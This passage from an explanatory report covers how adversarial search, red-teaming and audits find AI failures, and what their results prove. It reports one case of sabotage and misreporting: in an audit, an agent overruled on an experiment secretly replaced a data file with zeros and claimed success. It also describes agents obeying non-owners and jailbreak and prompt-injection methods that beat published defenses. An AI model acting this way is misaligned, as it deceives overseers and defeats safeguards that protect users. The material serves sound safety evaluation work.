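Training a model on a risk score can also make that score less meaningful. In the password experiment, the score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and newly trained versions of a larger, 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token, and the newly trained version leaked it in none.

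The largest trained model had 8 billion parameters, and the evaluation covered only the kinds of prompt used in training. In the password experiment, the training data included the strong attacks that a small test would miss. A developer who already knows about a dangerous cluster can add it to the test directly. The training is useful if the developer needs many forecasts from small tests, but neither experiment shows that it helps with a cluster the developer has never seen.

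## How does adversarial search look for the worst case?

Adversarial search can find dangerous prompts that a random sample would probably miss. In the pharmacy example, a tester who suspected that the assistant trusted pasted documents too much could have written a faulty dosage table on the first day, before a real one spread among customers.

A search of this kind tries to solve an optimization problem:

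**maximize J(c) over all contexts c in S, with access A and budget B**

The objective J scores how badly the model behaves in a context. S is the set of contexts the searcher may use, A is what the searcher can see of the model, and B is a limit on queries, time or money. J and S determine the true worst case, and A and B affect how close a searcher can get to it. When an assessor asks what a particular attacker could achieve, such as a customer with no technical skills and one afternoon to try, A and B also become part of the definition of the worst case. Security researchers call such a description of the attacker a *threat model*.

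### How each choice changes the worst case

The simplest objective is the elicitation probability, p(c). If the pharmacy weights failures by severity instead, a context that produces a fatal dose 5 percent of the time may count as worse than one that produces a slightly excessive dose 98 percent of the time.

Researchers who study deliberate misuse often look for a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for many different requests. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a red-team leader at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), contrasts finding such a technique with getting a single toxic reply, because many harmful projects require a long series of answers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) calls a technique universal if it works on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects, which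 include biological weapons and hacking. By that standard, a model can answer many individual harmful requests and still have no universal jailbreak.

People also disagree about which outputs count as failures. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. An adversarial search would count the remaining outputs as failures if its objective rewarded any compliance, but not if it rewarded only useful help with causing harm.

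The set S matters just as much. Timm and colleagues sent their attacks as chat messages, so their results don't cover *indirect prompt injection*, where an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read. A product's design can also take away an attacker's options. Some agents settle on a plan before they read any outside text, though this design suits only a limited range of tasks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) left these agents out of its experiments because planted text couldn't have succeeded in most of the scenarios.

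Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the model's weights, attackers who see only the probabilities of its outputs, and attackers who see only the outputs. Knowing how a defense works also helps an attacker. MELON, a defense for agents, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions, since planted text must then have caused them. An automated search given no information about MELON beat it in 76 percent of cases with one model, and a search given its design did so in 95 percent.

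Whether a search finds anything can depend on how much time and compute it gets. UK AISI reports a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. Davies reports an increase from ten minutes to seven hours over a similar period. A tester with one hour would have broken the first model but not the second, though both had a universal jailbreak. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense isn't truly secure if a day on a GPU cluster can defeat it. That is the right standard against a determined attacker, but a developer worried mostly about casual misuse has reason to value a defense that takes seven hours to break.

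### Five ways to search

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop in which the searcher proposes contexts, scores the results, selects the best and updates how it proposes more. The main types of search differ in how they carry out these steps.

**Repeated sampling with variations** skips the update and runs many random variations of a prompt. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, which combine into over 100 million valid attacks, and tried 1,000 combinations at random. Against Grok 4.5, a model from SpaceXAI, 63 of the 1,000 were universal jailbreaks. At that rate, 11 tries give a better-than-even chance of finding one. If only one combination in 10,000 worked, the searcher would need about 6,900 tries for the same chance. This approach tests a wide range of attacks and is easy to run in parallel, but it doesn't use the results of earlier tries to improve later ones.

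Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, measured how much adversarial search improves when it learns from earlier attempts. They started with about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics from the internet, which allow over 8 trillion combinations of one request and two tactics. Random combinations succeeded in 8.8 percent of 10,000 attempts on Llama-3-70B, an older open model. They then trained a small neural network on the result of each attempt to choose the next combination from 500 candidates. The success rate was 15.5 percent when they set the network to favor unfamiliar combinations and 45.0 percent when they set it to favor combinations like those that had already worked. The second setting finds more failures, but it also makes the search more likely to stay on a weakness it has already found.

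An **attacker model** reads the target's replies and revises its prompts in response. In a tree search, it writes several versions, drops the weak ones and develops the others. This works well for finding a persuasive framing for a request, but badly when the only feedback is success or failure, because the attacker can't tell which attempts are better until one succeeds. Nasr and colleagues therefore had another model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. They also kept the best attempts of different lengths and styles, so that the search wouldn't settle too early on one approach.

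**Attackers trained by reinforcement learning** update their weights as they learn. Training takes a lot of compute, but the finished attacker can write prompts for new targets without starting over. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained attackers that succeeded on every request in a subset of AdvBench against Llama-3.1 8B. Some of their early attackers relied almost entirely on telling the target to repeat the desired text. They fixed this by training in rounds and penalizing prompts that earlier rounds would have produced. Attackers can also exploit flaws in the scoring. One attacker trained by Nasr and colleagues raised its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defense.

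**Gradient-guided search** requires the model's weights. The searcher calculates which token changes should make the target output more likely, tests the most promising and keeps the best. This method can find strings that no person would think of. But text can't change gradually as an image can, and a small change in wording may have a large effect, so the calculation is often inaccurate. GCG, a well-known method, makes about 256,000 queries to optimize 20 tokens. The resulting strings are often gibberish, which a filter can easily detect.

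**People** can invent strategies that no program contains and recognize failures that nobody defined in advance. In Shapira's *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks with live agents that had email accounts and file systems. They documented eleven cases, including agents that obeyed people other than their owners. But skilled people are expensive, and contestants look for the kinds of attacks that win prizes. Nasr and colleagues ran a $20,000 contest with over 500 participants, and part of the money went to whoever found the shortest successful attack.

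Contestants and an automated search both attempted 29 of the same scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69 percent, using up to 800 queries per scenario. This compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

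Many developers test a defense by running a fixed list of known attacks against it. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defenses, most of which had reportedly stopped nearly all attacks. They designed attacks for each defense, and these succeeded over 90 percent of the time against most of them.

The table shows some of the results for indirect prompt injection. The fixed attack is a standard template from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

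| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
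| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini results show the problem with fixed tests most clearly. The template never worked on this model, even with no defense, so a developer who added any of these defenses could have reported an attack success rate of zero. The search shows that PromptGuard made no difference and that Spotlighting probably helped. A fixed list of attacks becomes less informative as developers train models and build filters to stop those attacks.

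At least one defense slowed the search. The median successful search against Gemini 2.5 Pro took 13 queries without a defense and 46 with PIGuard. Attack tests don't measure how the two filters affect ordinary tasks. With PIGuard, Gemini completed only 39 percent of these tasks, down from 74 percent, while PromptGuard barely affected them.

### Searches of 2026 models

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks remains in newer models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the answer as harmful.

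| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One persuasive rewrite, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search with feedback | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

A developer who tried only the fixed disguises would have concluded that Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were almost immune. Success didn't always depend on feedback, though. Against Fable 5.1, a single fresh rewrite did nearly as well as the tree search, and about half of the tree search's successes against the two Fable models came at the first of its three steps.

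Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of Fable 5.1's apparent decline from Fable 5. Fable 5 did not answer 44 percent of the prompts in the last two rows. Among the prompts each model answered, the tree search succeeded about equally often against Fable 5 (9.7 percent) and Opus 4.8 (10.1 percent).

Timm and colleagues, by contrast, found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 or in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to HEAL Security, Anthropic has said that outside bounty hunters also found none in Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours. These results are compatible with Franco's because Franco had a different objective, counting every request separately and covering ten broad categories of harm. In cybersecurity, one of the subjects that Timm and colleagues tested, Franco's tree search succeeded against Fable 5 only 0.6 percent of the time.

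Other models were much easier to break. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. When an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations, 385 of 500 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. The random and expert attacks did best in the same subjects, so the expert was mostly better at exploiting weaknesses that random search had already exposed. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target because running them at this scale would have cost too much, so their clean results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't cover the kind of attack that did best in Franco's study.

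Adaptive methods can break well-defended systems. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

Public contests provide fresh attacks on a larger scale. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31 attempts, and every model failed at least once. The organizers have repeated the contest several times, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Repeating it keeps the attacks from becoming another fixed list.

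### Looking for misconduct without an attacker

A model may also misbehave when nobody is trying to make it, and researchers use automated audits to search for such cases. In Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, a researcher writes a short description of a scenario. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates the tools over many turns. If a conversation is unproductive, the auditor can return to an earlier turn and try something different. A judge model scores the transcript. The objective of the search is evidence of misconduct, and the permitted set is whatever the auditor can stage.

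In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to explore situations where an agent could do serious harm, revising the scenarios as they read the transcripts. In one scenario, the model is a research agent whose objection to an experiment has been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in eight more. In one of the secret cases, it replaced a data file with zeros and reported that the experiment had succeeded. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs combined.

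Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. They developed the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model might behave just as badly in a version they never tried. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini mentioned that it might be in a test, though it sabotaged the experiment at about the same rate in the other eight.

Like other searchers, auditing agents can get stuck on an early idea. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent tasked with finding a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. A single agent succeeded 13 percent of the time. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42 percent.

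### Keeping the search realistic

An unrestricted search tends to end in contexts that would never occur in use. One remedy is to subtract points for unlikely text. Li and colleagues do this when they train their attackers. For a single context, the score is in essence:

score(c) = log p(c) + β × log P(c)

Here p(c) is the elicitation probability, P(c) is the probability that a language model assigns to the text of the prompt, and β sets how much likelihood matters. Suppose a string of gibberish causes a failure 98 percent of the time and has a text probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, while a normal question causes it 1 percent of the time and has a text probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. The gibberish scores higher when β is zero, but the question scores higher once β exceeds about 0.1. Li and colleagues also reward variety, and if the likelihood and variety terms both have a weight of 1, the ideal attacker produces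 each prompt in proportion to P(c) × p(c). If P described real use, these prompts would be a fair sample of those that lead to the failure.

But P(c) measures how natural a text is, while the deployment distribution D(c) measures how often it arrives. The pharmacy may never receive a fluent question about medieval falconry, but its customers may often paste in badly formatted tables to which a language model assigns low probability.

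Petri uses a cutoff instead of a penalty, which amounts to shrinking S. A classifier checks each of the auditor's turns and sends implausible ones back for rewriting before they reach the target. In Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a version of the tool, this filter is off by default and requires a realism score of at least 0.6 when turned on. The classifier has to allow some oddities, such as giving a model unusual authority, because the test depends on them, but it is meant to catch avoidable ones, such as tools that contradict themselves.

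Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that the filter and more realistic scenarios together cut the rate at which Claude models recognized a test by a median of 47.3 percent. The changes also led some models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because the opportunity for misconduct now came later, amid mundane material, and the models missed it. A lower rate of misconduct in a more realistic audit may therefore only reflect a weaker search.

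Auditors can also make audits more realistic by using material from actual products. In audits for reward hacking, researchers in Anthropic's fellows program gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The audits' average win rate in comparisons of realism rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, and the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. Even a perfectly realistic audit doesn't show how often a context will come up. A search can estimate that only if it keeps track of probabilities.

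## What does a successful or a failed search prove?

A successful search proves that a failure is possible. If a red team pastes a faulty dosage table into a chat with the pharmacy assistant and gets a dangerous dose, the assistant can recommend dangerous doses, however many other tests it passes. But the result doesn't show how often the assistant will do so in deployment. Customers pasted in the table ten times per million messages at launch and 10,000 times per million later, and the red team's transcript would have been the same both times.

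Assessors need to rule out a false alarm before relying on a finding. Kaur considers a procedure that sometimes reports a failure the model can't produce. If the chance of such a false report is ε, a reported failure can multiply the odds that the model is capable of it by up to 1/ε, or 100 when ε is 1 percent. Rerunning the prompt and having a person read the output both lower ε.

Fresh runs also correct a bias in the estimated elicitation probability. Suppose a searcher tries 1,000 prompts ten times each, and the model's true chance of failing is 1 percent on every one of them. The model will almost certainly fail at least twice in ten runs on at least one prompt, giving an estimate of 20 percent or more. The searcher will pick that prompt because the model happened to fail on it more often, so only fresh runs can give an unbiased estimate.

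Jones and colleagues warn that a reproducible failure may still be too rare to ever come up in use. For example, no customer would accidentally type a string of 20 unusual tokens found by a gradient-guided search. But an attacker might copy it, so a failure too rare to matter among ordinary users may matter a great deal if someone has a reason to cause it. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) optimized such strings on a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and tried them on the larger Qwen3-8B, where they worked for 15 percent of harmful requests.

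### What a failed search is worth

A search that finds nothing is good evidence only if it would probably have found a failure in an unsafe model. Kaur describes a search procedure with two numbers: q₁, the chance that it succeeds against a model with unacceptable risk, and q₀, the chance that it succeeds against a model with acceptable risk. The second number can be well above zero, because a persistent attacker may get some minor failure out of almost any model. A failed search multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by:

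(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

A successful search multiplies them by q₁/q₀. The table shows the results for someone who starts from even odds. The success rates are illustrative.

| Success against unsafe models (q₁) | Success against safe models (q₀) | Probability that the model is unsafe after a failed search | After a successful search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 85% | 40% | 51% |
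| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

Kaur calls the difference between these procedures their *discrimination*, measured in bits per trial. One failed search with the first procedure provides 3.17 bits. To provide as much evidence for a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000, a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure. Five failed searches with the second procedure provide only 2.92 bits. All three procedures break 90 percent of unsafe models, so an attack success rate measured on those models can't show which searches are useful.

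These figures treat a whole search campaign as one trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the last reply has run one trial, not 100. A second trial would have to start from scratch with another expert or another random seed. Even separate campaigns may share a blind spot. If the first procedure misses 10 percent of unsafe models because nobody on the team tries pasting in documents, four more campaigns by the same team will miss those models too, and five campaigns that find nothing will be no stronger evidence of safety than one.

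A search can also miss a failure that exists. Jones and colleagues name two causes, which need different remedies. If the optimizer stopped at a local optimum, where every small change makes the prompt less effective, restarting from other prompts may help. More computing power won't help if the optimizer searched the wrong kind of input, because the failure lies outside the set it is searching.

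Assessors can estimate q₁ by running the search on a model known to have the failure. Kaur says that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their searches succeed against them. The auditing agents described earlier are an exception, with known success rates of 13 percent for a single agent and 42 percent for a group. Even if these agents never raised false alarms, a failed audit would divide the odds of a hidden goal by only 1.15 for a single agent and 1.7 for the group.

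Testing only a few reference models leaves q₁ uncertain. If a search succeeds against nine of ten reference models, the 95 percent lower bound on q₁ is about 61 percent. If q₀ is 10 percent, a failed search would divide the odds by 2.3 at that lower bound, compared with 9 at the observed rate of 90 percent. The reference models also have to resemble the model under test. Kaur warns that the estimate of q₁ will be too high if the model under test hides its behavior when it recognizes a test and the reference models don't. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires models that assessors already know to be acceptable.

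Bertolino and Strigini similarly argue, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, that when a test of ordinary software finds no faults, the trust it can justify depends on how likely the program is to reveal its faults during testing.

### When can attack success rates be compared?

Developers often use attack success rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a new attack is stronger than an old one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for such comparisons in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The two rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (*conceptual coherence*), and each rate must estimate its quantity accurately (*measurement validity*).

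Their main example of incoherence is a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their method broke Llama 2 13B, a Meta model, on 89 percent of harmful requests, against 31 percent for GCG. Huang's method generated 392 answers to each request under different sampling settings and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful, while GCG used only one answer per request. If each try has a 1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, 392 tries have a 98 percent chance of producing at least one, so the extra tries alone could explain much of the difference.

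Chouldechova and colleagues also asked Llama 2 7B each of 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times, with a high randomness setting and no attack. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 attacks on this model scored 88 percent with about 50 tries per request, and most scored below 60 percent. The two studies used different graders, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, anyone proposing an attack that uses many tries should first show that it beats asking the same question repeatedly.

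Those 160 requests also illustrate a lack of measurement validity, since a high success rate on some of them doesn't show that a model is unsafe. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Complying would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

A grader's errors can make equally safe models look different. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to half of a set of requests, and a grader is right 80 percent of the time on both. It catches 76 percent of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16 percent of its acceptable answers, for a measured success rate of 46 percent. It catches 90 percent of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 30 percent of its acceptable answers, for a measured rate of 60 percent. The grader's overall accuracy doesn't show this difference in errors, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend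 reporting the grader's error rates separately for each model and attack.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found this problem with real graders. They ran GCG against Llama 2 and Llama 3 and gave the same 1,040 answers to eight automated graders, which produced success rates from 1.9 to 7.7 percent. One grader's success rate for Llama 3 was more than twice its rate for Llama 2, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Another grader's rate was more than twice as high for Llama 2, mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews written by Llama 3, though this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. One of the researchers labeled all the answers by hand and found similar success rates of 4.2 percent for Llama 2 and 5.0 percent for Llama 3.

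Small technical choices also affect how often a search succeeds. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B several times, changing details such as the chat format and the model's numerical precision. GCG's success rate varied from 71 to 85 percent across setups that a researcher might reasonably choose. A drop of ten percentage points between two published studies may therefore be due entirely to differences in setup rather than to the models.

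### Finding failures and measuring reliability

Software engineers have long distinguished between testing to find faults and testing to measure reliability. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (1998), Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues call these *debug testing* and *operational testing*. Debug testers choose inputs that they expect to cause failures, as a red team does. Operational testers draw inputs at random with the same probabilities as in actual use, which corresponds to sampling from the deployment distribution.

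To compare the two, Frankl and colleagues divide a program's failures into regions, where a region is a set of inputs that a single fix would repair. Let uᵢ be the chance that a random input in use falls in region i, and dᵢ the chance that a debug test does. If the developer fixes every region that a test reveals, the expected failure rate in use after T tests is:

**After debug testing:** Σ uᵢ × (1 − dᵢ)ᵀ

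**After operational testing:** Σ uᵢ × (1 − uᵢ)ᵀ

Suppose a model has 100 exotic failure regions, each of which comes up once in 100 million uses, and one ordinary region that comes up once in 1,000. A red team hits each exotic region with 0.5 percent of its tests and never tests the ordinary one. After 1,000 tests, it will have found about 99 of the exotic regions, but fixing them will cut the failure rate by only 0.1 percent. Testing a random sample of 1,000 uses would probably reveal only the ordinary region, but fixing whatever it revealed would cut the expected failure rate by 63 percent. When tests keep finding failures but the fixes hardly improve the product, as happens to the red team here, Frankl and colleagues call it "the debugger's nightmare."

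Debug testing does better than operational testing when testers know roughly where the important failures are. In one of the paper's examples, debug testing is good at finding the largest of 20 failure regions but bad at finding the other 19. After 400 tests, the expected failure rate is 0.226 percent with debug testing and 0.250 percent with operational testing. Operational testing has the lower rate after about 1,318 tests, and by 10,000 tests its rate is 0.07 percent, compared with 0.19 percent for debug testing. So the better method can change during testing, and testers won't know when, because that depends on failures they haven't found.

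When every remaining failure is extremely rare in use, random sampling will almost never find one, so debug testing is the only practical way to improve the software further. But Frankl and colleagues point out that even if debug testing makes the software more reliable, it can't show how reliable the software has become. The share of debug tests that fail has no fixed relation to the failure rate in use, and demonstrating a very low rate would take an infeasible amount of operational testing. Their analysis treats all failures as equally serious, so a red team that finds one catastrophic failure may do more good than these formulas suggest.

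### Estimating what a search has missed

A *fuzzer* is a program that looks for errors in another program by feeding it large numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) treats this as a search for new species, where a species might be a part of the code that an input reaches. The Good–Turing estimate described earlier gives the approximate chance that the next input will reveal a new species. If the fuzzer has found no errors yet, its first error would also count as a new species, so the estimate serves as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error.

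That bound describes inputs from the fuzzer. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, argue that it does not apply to what users encounter. A bug that a fuzzer hits constantly may never affect anyone, and a bug that it never hits may affect users constantly. They apply the same estimate to beta testers' reports, treating each report as a random draw from users' experience. Adversarial prompts are not random draws from that experience, so a red team that keeps finding the same few jailbreaks can't conclude that users will rarely meet a new failure.

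The estimate is also weaker than a confidence bound. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas show that it is too high on average, so they call it an upper bound. But in their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, it was at or above the true value in only 53 percent of samples.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* develops a bound that holds with a stated confidence, even if testers check it after every run and stop when they like. Testers can favor some contexts, but only if they know how much more or less common each context is in their test than in use. The bound also requires that no context be more than B times as common in use as in the test. Testers can guarantee this by drawing a share 1/B of their contexts from the deployment distribution. Most red teams don't know these relative frequencies for the prompts they invent.

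The method also needs a consistent rule for deciding whether a failure is new, and reliable labels for at least a random share of the runs. On logged coding sessions, testers with reliable labels for every session needed an average of 3,045 of them to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 percent. With a cheaper automated grader, they needed only 896 reliable labels but had to run 8,943 sessions.

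### Measuring the effort needed to cause a failure

A success rate doesn't show how much effort the search took. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare a model that complies with a harmful request immediately with one that complies only on the tenth attempt. With a budget of ten attempts, the success rate is 100 percent for both. They therefore measure effort by the number of arithmetic operations the attack requires, including those of the target model, any attacker model and the grader. Their main metric is the average computation per request by the time the attack has succeeded on half of the requests.

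They applied this measure to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the computation needed for GCG rose 20-fold, from 20 trillion to 400 trillion operations. For an attack that tries prewritten templates, it rose only 2.8-fold, from 8.2 trillion to 22.8 trillion. An attacker can choose the method that needs less computation, so against these two attacks the largest model is only about 2.8 times as hard to break as the smallest.

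Even the most compute-intensive of these attacks took only about one to three minutes per request on a single graphics processor. The experiments used small open models, allowed only ten attempts and left out attacks designed for a particular defense. Where an attack never reached 50 percent success, the paper lists the compute required as infinite, which means only that ten attempts weren't enough.

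An attacker's effort can also be measured in hours of expert time, which matter when an attack needs skill, or in number of queries, which matters when a developer can spot and ban suspicious accounts. Any such figure is only an upper bound on the effort needed, because someone may invent an easier method. Finding a jailbreak can also take much more effort than reusing it. If an expert takes seven hours to find one and posts it online, the next person needs only minutes.

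Measuring effort also helps assessors judge a failed search. Suppose half of experts break a comparable model within seven hours, and their chance of success is the same in every hour. An expert then has only a 9 percent chance of breaking that model in one hour, so a failed one-hour search is weak evidence that the model being assessed is safer than the comparable one.

### Testing again after a fix

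Once a search has found failures, the developer usually trains the model to behave well on the prompts that produced them. Those prompts then stop being a useful test, because a model that has learned only to refuse those prompts will pass, as will one that has learned a general lesson. In Kaur's terms, q₁ and q₀ are both close to zero, so passing the test barely changes the odds.

For the formulas in their comparison, Frankl and colleagues assume that a fix repairs a whole failure region and creates no new failures, though they acknowledge that a real fix may cover only the part of the region that the tester was looking at. Both assumptions are especially doubtful for a language model, because training changes its behavior on many prompts at once.

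Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version called SafeRL, which its developers had trained to resist attacks written in ordinary language. This table shows the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded within ten attempts.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | SafeRL version |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker model rewrites the request | 98% | 75% |
| Prewritten templates | 86% | 83% |
| GCG | 36% | 67% |

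A developer who retested only with rewritten requests would have seen a clear improvement, even though GCG's success rate had nearly doubled. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the natural prompts used in training and the strange strings GCG produces, but they didn't test that explanation.

Later training for other purposes can also undo a fix. Tulu 3 is an open model with a released version from each stage of training. The template attack succeeded on 50 percent of requests after the model was trained on example answers, 67 percent after it was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 90 percent after a final stage that rewarded correct answers. A test result from an early stage may therefore not apply to the final model.

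Developers can still use a search to test a model after training on its results if they hold out some of the failures it found. Suppose a red team finds 200 failures, and the developer trains on 150 of them. If the new model fails on none of the 150 but on 10 of the other 50, the fix has worked on about 80 percent of similar prompts. The 50 prompts still come from the same search, so a held-out set of rewritten requests would not have revealed SafeRL's increased weakness to GCG, which took a different kind of search to find.

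## Can a search for failures also measure how often they occur?

A search for failures usually reveals little about how often a model fails, because it favors contexts in which the model does badly. But if we know how strongly the search favored each context, we can correct for the bias. *Importance sampling* does this by drawing contexts from a distribution in which failures are more common than in the distribution of interest, then weighting each failure to estimate the original rate.

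Let P(x) be the probability of x under the distribution the assessor cares about, called the *target*, and Q(x) its probability under the distribution the assessor samples from, called the *proposal*. Here x can be a prompt, an answer or a whole conversation, and f(x) is 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure rate under the target is:

Σ P(x) × f(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x)

The two sides are equal because Q(x) cancels. The right side is an average over draws from Q in which each failure counts P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1, so n draws give:

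**estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ [P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)] × f(xᵢ)**

Density ratios work here as they do when correcting an old sample for changed traffic, except that the assessor now chooses the distribution to sample from.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in 10,000 runs, while a modified version does so in 10 percent of runs. Suppose also that the modified version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give each particular harmful answer, so each one gets a weight of 0.001. In 500 runs, the modified version fails about 50 times, and the estimate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Its relative standard error is √[0.9/(500 × 0.1)], or about 13 percent. Sampling the original model directly would take about 555,000 runs to reach the same precision.

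In practice, the weights vary from one failure to the next, which makes the estimate noisier. The ideal proposal would produce only failures, each in proportion to its probability under the target. Every weight would then equal the true failure rate, so a single draw would be enough to find it. Building this proposal requires already knowing the failure rate, so researchers look for approximations.

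### Failures that the proposal misses

Now suppose the original model fails in two different ways, each once in 20,000 runs, and the modified version fails in only one of these ways, still in 10 percent of runs. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0005, and 500 runs give an estimate of about 5 failures per 100,000 runs, half the true rate of 10. The standard error is still 13 percent of the estimate, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 3.7 to 6.3 per 100,000 and excludes the true rate. More runs would narrow the interval, but it would still center on about 5.

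Importance sampling is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the target can. Language models give almost any text at least a tiny probability, so this condition is easy to meet, but a single test can still be badly wrong. If the modified version produced the missing kind of failure once in a million runs, each one would have a weight of 50. About 99.95 percent of 500-run tests would contain none of these failures and give half the true rate. In the rest, a single one would raise the estimate to about 10 percent, a thousand times too high. These errors cancel only over a huge number of tests, and an assessor usually runs just one.

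A common precaution, *defensive mixing*, takes a fixed share of the draws from the target. If that share is 10 percent, no weight can exceed 10. But the missing kind of failure would still turn up only about once in 170,000 draws, so a 500-run test would almost certainly miss it. An importance-sampling estimate is therefore reliable only for the kinds of failure that the proposal produces fairly often.

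### Rare answers to a single prompt

Importance sampling is easiest to apply to a model's answers to one fixed prompt, because anyone with the model's weights can calculate the probability of an answer under both the original model and a modified version.

Angell and colleagues built their proposals with *activation steering*. They averaged a model's internal activations over unsafe examples, subtracted the average over safe ones, and added the difference back in while the model wrote its answer. A strongly steered model fails often but writes answers that the original would rarely give, which makes the importance weights vary widely. They therefore blended the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switched to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the settings on a tenth of the requests and used them for all 313.

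Across five open models, the method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers per request with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. When the number of ordinary answers per request went from one to 10,000, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.0 to 27.1 percent for Phi-4, from 0.3 to 17.9 percent for Olmo-3-7B and from 16.6 to 99.5 percent for Llama-3.2-1B, in addition to the sharp rises for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B described earlier. These counts required over three million answers per model.

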